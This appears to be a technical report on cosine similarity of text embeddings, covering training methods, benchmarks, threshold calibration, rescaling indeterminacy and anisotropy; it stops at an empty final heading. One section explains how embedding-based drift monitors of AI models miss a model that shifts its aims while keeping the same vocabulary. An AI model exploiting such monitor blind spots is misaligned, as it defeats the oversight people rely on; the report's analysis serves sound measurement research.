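# Cosine similarity of text embeddings as a measure of sameness of meaning, and its failures as a safety metric

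## How texts become vectors and what their cosine measures

A text embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a piece of text. A neural network called an embedding model turns texts of any length into vectors with the same number of entries, usually several hundred. Its developers train it so that texts people would call similar get vectors pointing in nearly the same direction. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors. It ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (a right angle) to −1 (opposite directions). Search engines use it to rank documents against a query, deduplication programs to merge near-copies, and semantic caches to decide whether to reuse a stored answer for a new question.

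Cosine similarity is older than neural text models. *Semantics at an Angle* (You, 2025) traces its popularity to document retrieval in the 1970s, when the SMART system represented each document by counts of its words. A long article and a short note on the same subject have very different word totals but use words in similar proportions. The angle between their vectors depends only on those proportions, so it is small despite the difference in length.

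Researchers who study the safety of language models have since used the score to draw conclusions about beliefs or aims. They compare what a language model writes now with what it wrote earlier, or what its users write in one period with what they write in the next, and interpret the change in cosine. The embedding model in such a study is used only for measurement and is separate from the language model being studied.

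### From tokens to one vector

An embedding model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one in a table. At this point "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. The model then passes the vectors through the layers of a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Each layer updates every token's vector using the vectors around it, so the output vectors, called contextual vectors, are different for "bank" in the two sentences.

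Comparing texts requires one vector per text, so pooling reduces the token vectors to a single vector. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) tested three methods: keeping only the vector of a special token at the start of the text, averaging all the token vectors, and taking the largest value in each dimension. It used averaging by default, and that method remains in use. A word such as "not" contributes one term to the average, though the layers before pooling can spread its effect to the vectors of neighbouring tokens.

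EmbeddingGemma 2, a small open model from Google, is a current example, as of October 2026, of how a text becomes a vector. Its 24 transformer layers represent each token as 512 numbers. The model averages these over the tokens, uses a learned matrix to convert the 512 averages into 768 numbers, and divides the resulting vector by its length (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026, *EmbeddingGemma 2*). Every vector then has length 1, so every text is a point on a sphere in 768 dimensions. The developers also put a short description of the task before many inputs, such as a label marking the text as a search query. The network processes this description along with the text, so one sentence can have several embeddings.

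### The cosine worked by hand

For two vectors u and v the formula is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The dot product u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the length of u, ‖u‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Three texts might have the embeddings u = (2, 1, 2), v = (1, 2, 2) and w = (−2, 1, 2). Each vector has length 3, since its squared components sum to 9. The dot product of u and v is 2·1 + 1·2 + 2·2 = 8, so their cosine is 8/(3·3) = 8/9, or about 0.89. The dot product of u and w is −4 + 1 + 4 = 1, so their cosine is 1/9, or about 0.11. Doubling v to (2, 4, 4) doubles both its dot product with u, to 16, and the product of their lengths, to 18, so the cosine is still 8/9.

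Some systems report Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between the two points. For vectors of length 1 this is the same information in another form. Expanding the square gives

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2(u · v) = 1 + 1 − 2 cos(u, v) = 2(1 − cos(u, v))

In the example, dividing u and v by 3 gives (2/3, 1/3, 2/3) and (1/3, 2/3, 2/3). They differ by 1/3 in two places, so the squared distance is 2/9, which is 2(1 − 8/9). For vectors of length 1, a larger cosine always means a smaller distance, so the two measures rank any set of pairs in the same order, and switching between them cannot fix a bad ranking. Reimers and Gurevych found that Euclidean distance gave roughly the same results as cosine even on vectors they had not scaled to length 1.

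Cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors. You (2025) points to evidence that length can carry information, such as how informative a word is, and notes that by April 2025 embedding services from OpenAI and Google already returned vectors scaled to length 1, which leaves their customers with only the direction.

The hand-made example also misleads because it has only three dimensions, where two arbitrary directions can easily have a cosine of 0.5. In 768 dimensions, random directions have cosines close to 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.036 (1/√768). But many models bunch their embeddings in a narrow range of directions (anisotropy), so unrelated texts score well above 0. With these models, a cosine of 0.3 is not the overwhelming evidence of a connection that it would be if embeddings were spread evenly over the sphere.

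### Where the meaning comes from

Any meaning the score has comes from training, not from the formula. The oldest idea behind that training is the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words occurring in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Word2vec, a word-embedding method of the 2010s, applies the hypothesis by raising the dot product between a word's vector and the vectors of words that occur near it in real text, and lowering the dot product with the vectors of words drawn at random. "Doctor" and "nurse" end up close together because they occur in similar contexts, even though the program is never given the meaning of either word.

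Embeddings learned only from which words appear together work badly for whole sentences. BERT, a transformer that Google researchers published in 2018, learned by filling in missing words, and practitioners began averaging its contextual vectors to make sentence embeddings. Reimers and Gurevych compared the cosines of these embeddings with human ratings of sentence pairs, on a scale where 100 means that the cosines and the ratings rank the pairs in exactly the same order. Averaged BERT vectors scored 54.8 across seven datasets, below the 61.3 for averaged word vectors that are the same in every context.

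Sentence-BERT addresses this by training BERT further on labelled sentence pairs. Identical copies of BERT process the two sentences, and each copy's output is pooled into an embedding. From the two embeddings, the system learns to predict whether the first sentence entails the second (meaning the second must be true if the first is), contradicts it, or does neither. After one pass through about a million such pairs, the base model scored 74.9. The design also makes large comparisons much faster. When BERT has to process both sentences together, finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences takes almost 50 million runs, or about 65 hours on the hardware of the time. Sentence-BERT processes each sentence only once and finishes in about five seconds. However, it has to compress each sentence without access to the one it will be compared with.

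Contrastive training builds the cosine into the training objective itself. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, start from a batch of matching pairs. For each text they compute the cosine with its own match, s⁺, and the cosines with the matches of the other texts in the batch, s⁻, which serve as non-matches. The loss for that text, the quantity that training makes small, is

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ) ) ]

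The loss function converts each cosine into a positive weight, then takes minus the logarithm of the true match's share of the total weight. A share near 1 gives a loss near 0. The temperature τ is a small constant that sets how strongly a difference in cosine affects the weights.

Gao and colleagues obtained matches in two ways. The unsupervised version pairs each sentence with itself. The network processes the sentence twice with different random parts switched off, which produces two slightly different vectors. This version averaged 76.3 on the human ratings. The supervised version used entailment pairs as matches and added contradictions as "hard negatives", which are non-matches that closely resemble the original. It averaged 81.6.

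The loss depends only on the differences between cosines. A match at 0.9 and a non-match at 0.8 give exactly the same loss as 0.3 and 0.2, because the common shift cancels out of the fraction. At a temperature of 0.01, a gap of 0.1 makes the match's weight about 22,000 times that of the non-match, so training does little to lower the non-match's cosine any further. The EmbeddingGemma 2 team added terms to the loss to address this. One pushes random pairs toward right angles, and others act directly on the scores of matches and hard negatives, "to calibrate the absolute score distribution for threshold-based tasks".

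The choice of matching pairs for training determines what kind of closeness the cosine measures. Hardly any of the usual choices amount to sameness of meaning in the strict sense, where each text follows from the other. Entailment can hold in only one direction. For example, "A man is playing a guitar" entails "A man is playing an instrument", but not the reverse. The training mixture for EmbeddingGemma 2 includes question answering and web search, where a question is matched with a passage that answers it. A question makes no claim, so it and the passage cannot entail each other. The texts in all these pairs are matched because they belong together for some purpose.

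### How people's ratings enter

Developers check embedding models against human judgment, and the standard test is semantic textual similarity (STS). *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) introduced the STS Benchmark, which contains 8,628 English sentence pairs from news, image captions and online forums. Each pair has a rating from 0 to 5. A 5 means that the two sentences have the same meaning, as with "The bird is bathing in the sink" and "Birdie is washing itself in the water basin". A 3 means that they are roughly equivalent but some important information differs or is missing, a 1 that they share only a topic, and a 0 that they have no overlap. Five crowd workers rated each of the 2017 pairs, and the organisers averaged their ratings.

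These ratings measure how much two sentences overlap in meaning, not whether they agree. In one pair from the 2017 data, one sentence describes a girl in water with goggles and a swimming cap, and the other describes a girl in water without them. The sentences can't both be true of the same girl, yet the average human rating was 3.0.

To score a model, researchers compute the cosine for every pair and compare the cosines with the ratings. The 2017 organisers used Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the cosines and ratings follow a linear relationship. Reimers and Gurevych considered it badly suited to the purpose and used Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the cosines and the ratings separately, then correlates the ranks. With n pairs and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. A value of 1 means the two rankings are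 identical.

An experiment in *SimCSE* suggests that a model can get a respectable score on this test just by recognising subject matter. Gao and colleagues trained the model to treat different kinds of sentence pairs as matches, then measured rank correlation on the benchmark's development set. Training on entailment pairs gave 84.9, and training on contradictory pairs still gave 77.6. Contradictory captions usually describe the same scene, while the random non-matches in the batch describe other scenes, so the model still learned to recognise subject matter. Adding contradictions as hard negatives to the entailment training raised the score from 84.9 to 86.2.

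STS is now one category inside MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, which is the usual basis for calling an embedding model the best. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (August 2026) ranks 36 models on a version with five categories: retrieval, classification, clustering, STS and pair classification. Octen-8B has the highest overall score of the embedding models, 77.2, and is statistically tied with the top-ranked model, a general language model that scores 77.6. Qwen3-E-4B leads on STS with 88.8 and SFR-2 on classification with 90.8. On the multilingual edition, MMTEB, Google reports 69.9 in *Gemini Embedding 2* (2026), against 68.32 for its previous model. The task sets differ, so 69.9 and 77.2 are not comparable. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026) finds that the order of models depends critically on how the scores from separate datasets are combined. A top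 ranking is good evidence that a model retrieves and sorts well, but much weaker evidence that it can tell whether two texts make the same claim, since most of the average comes from other tasks.

### Why 0.8 is not a fixed amount of similarity

Rank correlation leaves the scale of the scores entirely open. Here are five pairs with invented cosines from two models:

| Human rating | Model A | Model B |
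| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Both models have a rank correlation of exactly 1, but a cosine of 0.80 means "mostly equivalent" in the first and "same topic at best" in the second.

Real models differ by about this much. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) ran six widely used embedding models on the 1,379 test pairs of the STS Benchmark, with human ratings rescaled from 0 to 1. All six ordered the pairs about equally well, with rank correlations with the human ratings between 0.81 and 0.86. But pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating between 0.70 and 0.76 for three of the models, 0.63 for a fourth, and only about 0.2 for e5-base and gte-base. E5's developers trained it at a temperature of 0.01, the value used in the arithmetic above, and 82.6% of its test scores were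 0.8 or higher.

This becomes a practical problem when someone sets a threshold, the cosine at or above which a program treats two texts as similar. A false positive is a pair that passes but is not truly similar, and a false negative is a truly similar pair that fails. Precision is the share of passing pairs that are truly similar, and recall is the share of truly similar pairs that pass. Raising the threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall.

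Tacheny counted a pair as truly similar if people rated it 0.8 or more, which holds for 24.5% of the test set, about 338 pairs. From his percentages one can work out what the same threshold of 0.8 does with two of the models:

| | all-mpnet-base-v2 | gte-base |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs that pass | 241 | 1,165 |
| Truly similar among them | 177 | 338 |
| False positives | 64 | 827 |
| False negatives | 161 | about 0 |
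| Precision | 73.4% | 29.0% |
| Recall | about 52% | about 100% |

The first model misses nearly half of the similar pairs, and the second catches them all only by accepting almost every pair. The same threshold therefore means different things for different embedding models, so one copied from a paper that used another model loses its original meaning.

Tacheny proposes calibrating each model separately by fitting an increasing curve that translates its cosines into human ratings. After calibration, precision at 0.8 was between 79% and 86% for all six models. But an increasing curve never reverses the order of two pairs, so a contradiction that scored above a paraphrase still does. And when Tacheny applied the fitted curves to two other datasets, whose raters had followed different instructions, the calibrated values no longer matched the ratings. The six models are also fairly small, and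 none is among the 2026 leaders, so the exact figures are weak evidence about Octen-8B or Gemini Embedding 2. They do show that a model can rank pairs well even when its raw cosines can't be read as human ratings.

### Four things that go by the name of similarity

People who rate how similar sentences are also face a problem of interpretation, because "similar" doesn't specify in what respect. Four respects matter for safety measurement, and two texts can easily match in one but differ in another.

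| What the texts share | First text | Second text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Topic | The council raised bus fares in March. | Bus drivers in the city work nine-hour shifts. |
| Claim | The council raised bus fares in March. | In March the council made bus travel more expensive. |
| Stance | The fare rise hurts people who cannot afford a car. | The council should drop the fare rise, because ridership will collapse. |
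| Style | Honestly? Worst bus ride of my life, lol. | Honestly? Best soup of my life, lol. |

The texts in the stance pair both oppose the fare rise but give different reasons. Those in the style pair differ in both subject and verdict. Only the pair in the second row has the same meaning in the strict sense.

A single cosine cannot measure the four separately. A human rating of overall similarity has the same problem. *C-STS* (2023) models it as a weighted sum, Σ wᵢ simᵢ, of similarities in separate respects, with weights that each rater chooses but does not state. The paper proposed naming one respect and asking raters only about that. But when Tu, Xu and colleagues (2024) relabelled the task's validation data in *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity*, they disagreed with the original labels on 55% of the items, partly because of plain errors and partly because the named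 respects were ill-defined.

An embedding model also has weights of this kind, in effect, and the ones it learns from its training data can be quite wrong for a new purpose. Reimers and Gurevych tested models on 6,000 pairs of arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, where raters called two arguments similar only if they made the same claim for the same reason. InferSent, an earlier sentence-embedding model, had a rank correlation of 68.0 on the STS Benchmark but only 26.6 on these pairs. Sentence-BERT reached 74.1 after training on arguments from all three topics, but only 50.7 when tested on a topic it had not trained on. Political and moral arguments are much closer to what a safety researcher wants to measure than captions of everyday scenes are.

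### The two safety uses

Entrenchment is the hardening of existing beliefs until evidence no longer changes them or alternatives disappear. To look for it, a researcher collects model outputs or user messages from successive periods, computes the average cosine among the texts in each period, and checks whether it rises. A rise directly shows only that the texts have become more similar. To infer entrenchment, the researcher must also assume that the writers are saying the same things, that they hold fewer views, and that they hold them more firmly. An election can make everyone's messages more similar in topic while opinion stays as divided as before, and a shared writing assistant can make them more similar in style. Even if the claims do converge, the reason may be that people have seen the same good evidence, in which case they would change their minds if the evidence changed. Nothing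 in the cosine formula measures resistance to evidence, which is the core of the definition.

Drift is a change over time in what a model says or aims at, measured from a fixed reference. To detect it, a monitor stores the embedding of a reference text, such as the model's instructions or a set of approved answers, and computes the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between that embedding and the embedding of each new output. If the distance passes a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. A user who changes the subject can trigger a false positive, because a new topic moves the embedding a long way even if the model's aims haven't changed. False negatives are more worrying, because a model may start to recommend what it used to warn against, in the same vocabulary, and the embeddings of its outputs may hardly move.

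So a high score is reassuring in a drift monitor and alarming in a study of entrenchment, but interpreting it in either case requires the null distribution, meaning the scores to expect when there is no drift or entrenchment. Real drift is also presumably rare, which lowers a monitor's precision (the share of its alarms that are correct). Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations have drifted, and a monitor catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It raises 585 alarms, of which 495 are false, so its precision is about 15% despite a recall of 90%. If half of the conversations had drifted, the same monitor would have a precision of about 95%. Precision on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to precision in actual use.

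## A factorisation model whose training does not fix the cosines

For some models, training does not determine the cosines, although this report has so far assumed that it does. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), who work at Netflix, studied a common kind of recommender system, whose vectors stand for users and the items they choose. They found that many different sets of vectors can make the same predictions and reach the same training loss, yet have different cosines. They therefore warned generally against "blindly using cosine-similarity". Whether the warning applies to text embeddings depends on how the embedding model was trained.

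### The model and its two penalties

The data form a matrix X with a row for each user and a column for each item. An entry might be 1 if the user watched a film and 0 otherwise. For p items, the model learns two matrices, A and B, each with p rows and k columns, such that

X ≈ XABᵀ

Row i of B is the embedding of item i. A user's embedding is a row of XA, the sum of the rows of A for the items that user has chosen. The predicted score for a user and an item is the dot product of their embeddings. Training does not use cosines. Practitioners compute them afterwards, for instance to find items similar to a given one.

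Training minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large numbers, which limits how closely the model can memorise its data. Steck and colleagues compared two versions. The product penalty applies to A and B multiplied together:

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

Separate penalties apply to the user embeddings and the item embeddings individually:

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Here ‖ ‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In linear models, the product penalty is equivalent to dropout, which randomly deletes inputs during training. Separate penalties work like weight decay, which shrinks the parameters directly. In earlier experiments that the paper cites, the product penalty was more accurate on held-out data than separate penalties.

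### Rescaling a dimension

Choose a positive number for each of the k dimensions and put these numbers on the diagonal of a matrix D. Multiply the columns of A by them and divide the columns of B by them. The product of the two matrices stays the same:

(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = ADD⁻¹Bᵀ = ABᵀ

With the product penalty, A and B enter the loss only through ABᵀ, so the loss is the same for every D, but the angles between items depend on D. Rescaling by D changes the dot product of items i and j from Σ bᵢₗbⱼₗ, summed over the dimensions l, to Σ bᵢₗbⱼₗ/dₗ², and it also changes the items' lengths.

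Two items and two users are enough to show the effect. Multiply the first coordinate of each item by 3 and divide the first coordinate of each user by 3:

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Items | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (3, 1) and (3, −1) |
| Users | (3, 1) and (3, −1) | (1, 1) and (1, −1) |
| First user's scores | 4 and 2 | 4 and 2 |
| Second user's scores | 2 and 4 | 2 and 4 |
| Cosine of the two items | 0 | 0.8 |
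| Cosine of the two users | 0.8 | 0 |

The items' new cosine is (3·3 − 1·1)/(√10 · √10) = 8/10. Any other factor c gives (c² − 1)/(c² + 1), which is −0.8 for c = 1/3 and 0.98 for c = 10. Changing c can produce any cosine strictly between −1 and 1 without changing the recommendations. Dividing the vectors by their lengths afterwards doesn't help, because the cosine formula already does that.

Steck and colleagues worked out an extreme case in which the model has as many dimensions as there are items. Singular value decomposition writes the data as X = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors and Σ holds the singular values σᵢ, the strengths of the patterns in the data. The best solution under the product penalty is

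ABᵀ = V · diag(1/(1 + λ/σᵢ²)) · Vᵀ

One choice of D puts the whole diagonal factor into A and leaves B = V. The rows of V are then perpendicular too, so every item has a cosine of 0 with every other item. Another choice puts the factor into B, which gives the items quite different cosines. The cosines between users then equal those between the raw rows of X and don't depend on what the model learned.

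Separate penalties remove this freedom because they depend on the sizes of the user and item vectors themselves. In the example, the squared coordinates of all four vectors add up to 24 before and after the rescaling by 3. A factor of √3 reduces the sum to 16, the lowest possible value for these predictions, and gives the items a cosine of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. Training can still rotate all the vectors together, which leaves the angles between them unchanged.

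The cosine is now unique, but its value of 0.5 comes from dividing size evenly between users and items, which does not make it the right measure of how similar the two items are. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the unique solution gives the best similarities in practice.

### The simulation and the remedies

Steck and colleagues knew of no good measure of semantic similarity, so they tested the model on artificial data whose true groups they had set themselves. They assigned 1,000 items at random to five clusters, gave each item a popularity, and let 20,000 simulated users pick items according to their taste for each cluster and the item's popularity. They trained models with 50 dimensions under both kinds of penalty and plotted the cosines between all pairs of items in a grid sorted by cluster.

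The product penalty produced three very different grids under three choices of D, and separate penalties produced another. The authors avoided extreme choices of D, so the differences did not depend on contrived settings. They compared the grids only by eye, without scoring how well each recovered the clusters. The experiment illustrates that the choice of D can matter at a realistic number of dimensions, but it does not estimate how large the errors would be in a working recommender.

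The paper's most direct remedy is to train on the cosine itself. Another is to leave the embedding space and compare rows of the prediction matrix XABᵀ, which D cannot affect. In the example, the two users' rows are (4, 2) and (2, 4), with a cosine of 16/20 = 0.8 before and after the rescaling. The drawback is that each row has one entry for every item in the catalogue. Steck and colleagues also recommend correcting for popularity before or during training, for example by standardising each column of the data, because normalising only at the end can noticeably weaken the similarities.

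### Networks that are not linear

The proof covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues expected deep networks to have similar problems or worse, since different layers often have different penalties, but they did not test this. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) tested two small image classifiers by multiplying the vectors in the last hidden layer by an invertible matrix and the weights of the final layer by its inverse. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosines between pairs of images changed by an average of 0.13 in one network and 0.05 in the other. The sets of ten nearest neighbours before and after had a Jaccard overlap (shared members divided by all members of either set) of 0.72 in both networks, or about eight shared neighbours out of ten. Cain inserted the matrix by hand, so the result shows that equally good networks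 can have different cosines, but not how much the cosines would differ between two ordinary training runs.

Whether training fixes the cosines in a transformer depends on which vectors one compares. Among linear maps, only rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale preserve every cosine. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that attention, the step in which token vectors influence one another, allows many other linear maps. It takes dot products between "query" and "key" vectors, so a matrix that distorts the queries can be offset by another that distorts the keys. The cosine between two queries can therefore change while the network's output stays the same. But these matrices do not affect the vectors that pass from layer to layer, which are the ones that pooling averages.

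A language model uses its final vectors only to compute the probabilities of the next token. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that an invertible linear map on these vectors, with a matching change in the output weights, leaves those probabilities unchanged. Such a map can change the cosines, so training does not fix the cosines between averaged hidden vectors of a plain language model, much as in the Netflix example.

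### Models trained on the cosine itself

Most developers of current text embedding models compute the contrastive loss from cosines. Stretching one coordinate changes the cosines and therefore the loss, so D is no longer free. Bouhsine (2026) makes this the main point of *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, a direct reply to the Netflix paper. Bouhsine accepts the mathematics but attributes the problem to training with dot products and then comparing with cosines, and argues that the freedom to choose D disappears if the item vectors must have length 1 throughout training. A rescaled solution would then break the constraint.

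The published proof has a gap because it concludes that any rescaled dimension must be empty, when stretching one dimension can offset shrinking another. For example, the items (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 both have length 1. Multiplying their first coordinates by √1.5 and their second by √0.5 keeps both lengths at 1 but changes their cosine from 0 to 0.5. Adding a third item at (1, 0) rules out this rescaling, since that item's length would become √1.5. Each item adds one equation that the k scaling factors must satisfy. With thousands of varied items, the only solution is to leave every dimension unchanged, so the claim still holds for any realistic collection.

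Bouhsine also concedes that the constraint has to apply during training. Scaling the vectors to length 1 afterwards keeps any existing distortion, just as (3, 1) and (3, −1) keep their cosine of 0.8 when scaled. You's finding that commercial services return unit-length vectors is therefore no evidence about training, since a provider could train on dot products and divide by the length at the end.

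*When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (Feng and Watanabe, 2026) lists CLIP, which matches images with captions, and the BGE text embedding models as trained on cosines, and DPR, which matches questions with passages, as trained on dot products. The original Sentence-BERT's training on labelled pairs did not use cosines either. Its classifier multiplies the entries of the two embeddings, and the absolute differences between them, by learned weights. Multiplying one coordinate of every embedding by 3 and dividing the corresponding weights by 3 leaves the classifier's output unchanged, so the example also applies to this training.

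A mismatch between training and comparison does not always do harm. Feng and Watanabe trained versions of a retrieval model called Contriever with different parts of the cosine formula switched off. When training used the lengths of the document vectors, the model scored 33.4 out of 100 if it ranked documents by dot product but 27.3 if it ranked them by cosine, probably because the cosine discards lengths that training had made informative. When training scaled the documents to length 1 but not the queries, ranking by cosine scored 1.6 to 3.3 points higher than it did for models trained on the full cosine, across the models tested. Cosine training did better on STS, where neither text has a special role.

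The rescaling argument alone is therefore no reason for a safety study to distrust the scores of a cosine-trained embedding model. But, as with separate penalties, a unique cosine can still be a poor measure of meaning. It would be a good one under the assumptions of *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021), which proves that contrastive training on unit-length vectors then recovers the hidden factors behind the data up to a rotation. The cosines would then be exactly those of the true factors.

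In *InfoNCE*, Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024) object to the assumptions of earlier proofs, which required either that all factors vary equally between the two members of a matching pair or that some do not vary at all. In practice, all factors vary, but to different degrees. Their version of the loss drops this requirement and recovered more of the lost information on image datasets, but it was somewhat less accurate on later tasks. Tacheny's results for E5, which was trained on cosines, showed that such training also does not settle what a given score means.

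### Changing the formula: recos

Others have kept the embeddings and replaced the cosine. Ai (2026), in *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, proposes recos, which divides the dot product by a smaller number than the cosine does:

recos(u, v) = (u · v) / |u↑ · v↑|

The arrows mean that the entries of each vector are sorted in ascending order (if u · v is negative, one of the two is sorted in descending order). Sorting both vectors the same way gives the largest dot product that their entries allow. A cosine of 1 requires one vector to be a positive multiple of the other, but a recos of 1 only requires the largest entries to be in the same position, the second largest in the same position, and so on. For example, the vectors (1, 5.5, 2, 4) and (1, 8.5, 2, 4) have a cosine of about 0.98 and a recos of 1.

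Ai compared the two measures with 11 models on seven STS datasets. Recos had a higher rank correlation with human ratings than cosine similarity in 71 of the 77 pairs of model and dataset, tied in five and was lower in one. The gain is statistically significant but tiny, with the average rising from 65.83 to 66.12 on a scale of 100. CLIP gained most, at 0.96 points, while the text embedding models E5, BGE and GTE each gained about 0.1. By comparison, switching from E5 to GTE raises the cosine's score by more than 11 points on the same datasets.

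Recos also makes the indeterminacy worse. The rescaling that took the two items from a cosine of 0 to 0.8 takes their recos from 0 to 1, since (3, 1) and (3, −1) have their entries in the same order. Recos also changes under rotation, which does not affect cosines. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees lowers their recos from 1 to 0.8, so recos remains undetermined even with separate penalties, which fix the cosine. Ai acknowledges that the order of the entries is hard to interpret when the axes have no meaning of their own.

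A wider comparison suggests that a different formula is worth trying when embeddings are bunched together. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested 19 similarity measures, though not recos, on 19 models. For the ten models with well-spread embeddings, the best alternative to cosine improved the rank correlation by an average of 0.001, or 0.1 points on Ai's scale. For the nine with bunched embeddings, the average improvement was 0.055, and measures based on the order of the entries did best. Most of those nine were plain language models, but one was E5-Mistral, whose developers had trained it on cosines.

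## Why unrelated texts can score high: anisotropy in BERT and GPT-2

Training on the cosine determines the angles between embeddings, but it doesn't prevent anisotropy, the bunching of embeddings in similar directions that makes unrelated texts score well above 0. The usual measure of anisotropy is the average cosine between randomly chosen pairs. This average would be 0 if the embeddings pointed evenly in every direction, and it approaches 1 as they bunch together.

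### Random words in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) compared contextual word vectors from BERT and GPT-2, which are 12-layer transformers, and ELMo, an older kind of network with two layers. He ran sentences from the STS competitions through each model and recorded each word's vector at every layer. For each layer, he sampled 1,000 word occurrences at random and computed the average cosine similarity between their vectors.

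In GPT-2 the average was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. It also tended to rise with depth in BERT and ELMo, although it was higher in BERT's second-to-last layer than in its last. Only ELMo's input layer, which builds a word's vector from its letters and ignores the context, showed no anisotropy. Ethayarajh concluded that anisotropy is inherent to mixing context into word vectors, or at least a by-product of it. Context can't be the only cause, because earlier work he cites found anisotropy in word2vec's vectors, which are the same in every context.

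Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, repeated the measurement on 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia and published the average for every layer:

| Layer | BERT | GPT-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (input) | 0.066 | 0.484 |
| 4 | 0.283 | 0.549 |
| 8 | 0.326 | 0.461 |
| 11 | 0.506 | 0.640 |
| 12 (last) | 0.370 | 0.885 |

The same procedure gave 0.130 for word2vec. GPT-2's last layer has a somewhat lower average here than in Ethayarajh's study, so the average depends partly on the texts and sampling as well as the model.

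These averages change what an individual score means. Ethayarajh gives the example of a word whose vectors in different contexts have an average cosine of 0.95. If random words average 0, context hardly affects that word's vector, but if they average 0.99, the word's uses differ from one another more than unrelated words do. He therefore subtracted each layer's random-pair average from his other measurements. After this correction, words from the same GPT-2 sentence were no more similar than words picked at random, even though their raw cosines were high.

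### How a shared component raises every score

A simple way to get anisotropy is to add the same vector to every embedding. For example, two texts with the embeddings a = (1, 0, 0) and b = (0, 1, 0) have a cosine of 0. Adding c = (0, 0, 2) to both gives (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2). Their dot product is 4 and each has length √5, so their cosine is 4/5 = 0.8. Every embedding now contains c, so the higher cosine doesn't mean that these two texts are closer in meaning.

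Subtracting the mean reverses this if the collection is large enough for the individual parts to cancel. Suppose the collection also contains (−1, 0, 2) and (0, −1, 2). The mean of all four embeddings is then (0, 0, 2), and subtracting it gives back a and b, with a cosine of 0. The mean of the first two embeddings alone is (½, ½, 2). Subtracting that leaves (½, −½, 0) and (−½, ½, 0), whose cosine is −1 instead of 0, so a mean taken from too few texts introduces a new error.

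If every individual part has length 1, adding c changes a cosine of s to (s + 4)/5. Opposite vectors then have a cosine of 0.6 instead of −1, but the ranking of pairs by cosine stays the same. If the individual parts differ in length, the ranking can change too. For example, two parts of length 2 with a cosine of 0.5 have a dot product of 2, so adding c changes their cosine to (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75, which is below the 0.8 of the unrelated texts.

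Pooling can make the bunching worse. Averaging four tokens whose individual parts are at right angles to one another shortens the individual part from 1 to ½ but leaves the shared component at 2. Two unrelated averages like this have a cosine of 4/(4 + ¼), or about 0.94. This may partly explain why Parupudi, who averaged over whole texts, found a random-pair cosine of 0.996 for GPT-2, while Timkey and van Schijndel found 0.885 for single tokens.

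### A few dominant dimensions

The shared component in real models mostly lies in very few dimensions. The cosine is a sum over dimensions, and dimension i contributes uᵢvᵢ/(‖u‖‖v‖). Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each dimension's contribution over their random pairs. In GPT-2's last layer, one of the 768 dimensions accounted for 76% of the average cosine, and three together accounted for 97%. In layer 11 of BERT, a single dimension accounted for 88%. In word2vec, the largest share of any dimension was 3%. When they removed the five dimensions that contributed most, the average cosine was at most 0.25 in every layer of the four transformers they tested.

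A dimension with a large but constant value would have little effect on which pairs score as more similar, since it would add roughly the same amount to every cosine. To test for this, Timkey and van Schijndel correlated the cosines of the random pairs before and after removing the top dimensions. If those dimensions had only added a constant, the correlation would have stayed high. In BERT's layer 11, however, the cosines from the remaining 767 dimensions explained less than 5% of the variation in the original ones. In GPT-2's last layer, the cosines explained 23% after three dimensions were removed. Which pairs scored as similar therefore depended mostly on a few dimensions.

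Those numbers appear to have little to do with meaning. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the dominant dimensions respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, any two tokens in first position had an average cosine above 0.99, while tokens in other positions averaged 0.623. Setting GPT-2's dominant dimensions to zero in the last layer barely changed its predictions of the next token. This mismatch between the dimensions' effect on cosine and their effect on predictions was smaller in BERT, and Parupudi cites other work from 2021 in which removing BERT's outlying dimensions hurt the model. BERT may need these dimensions to function, but that doesn't make them a good basis for comparing meanings.

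### Frequent words score too low

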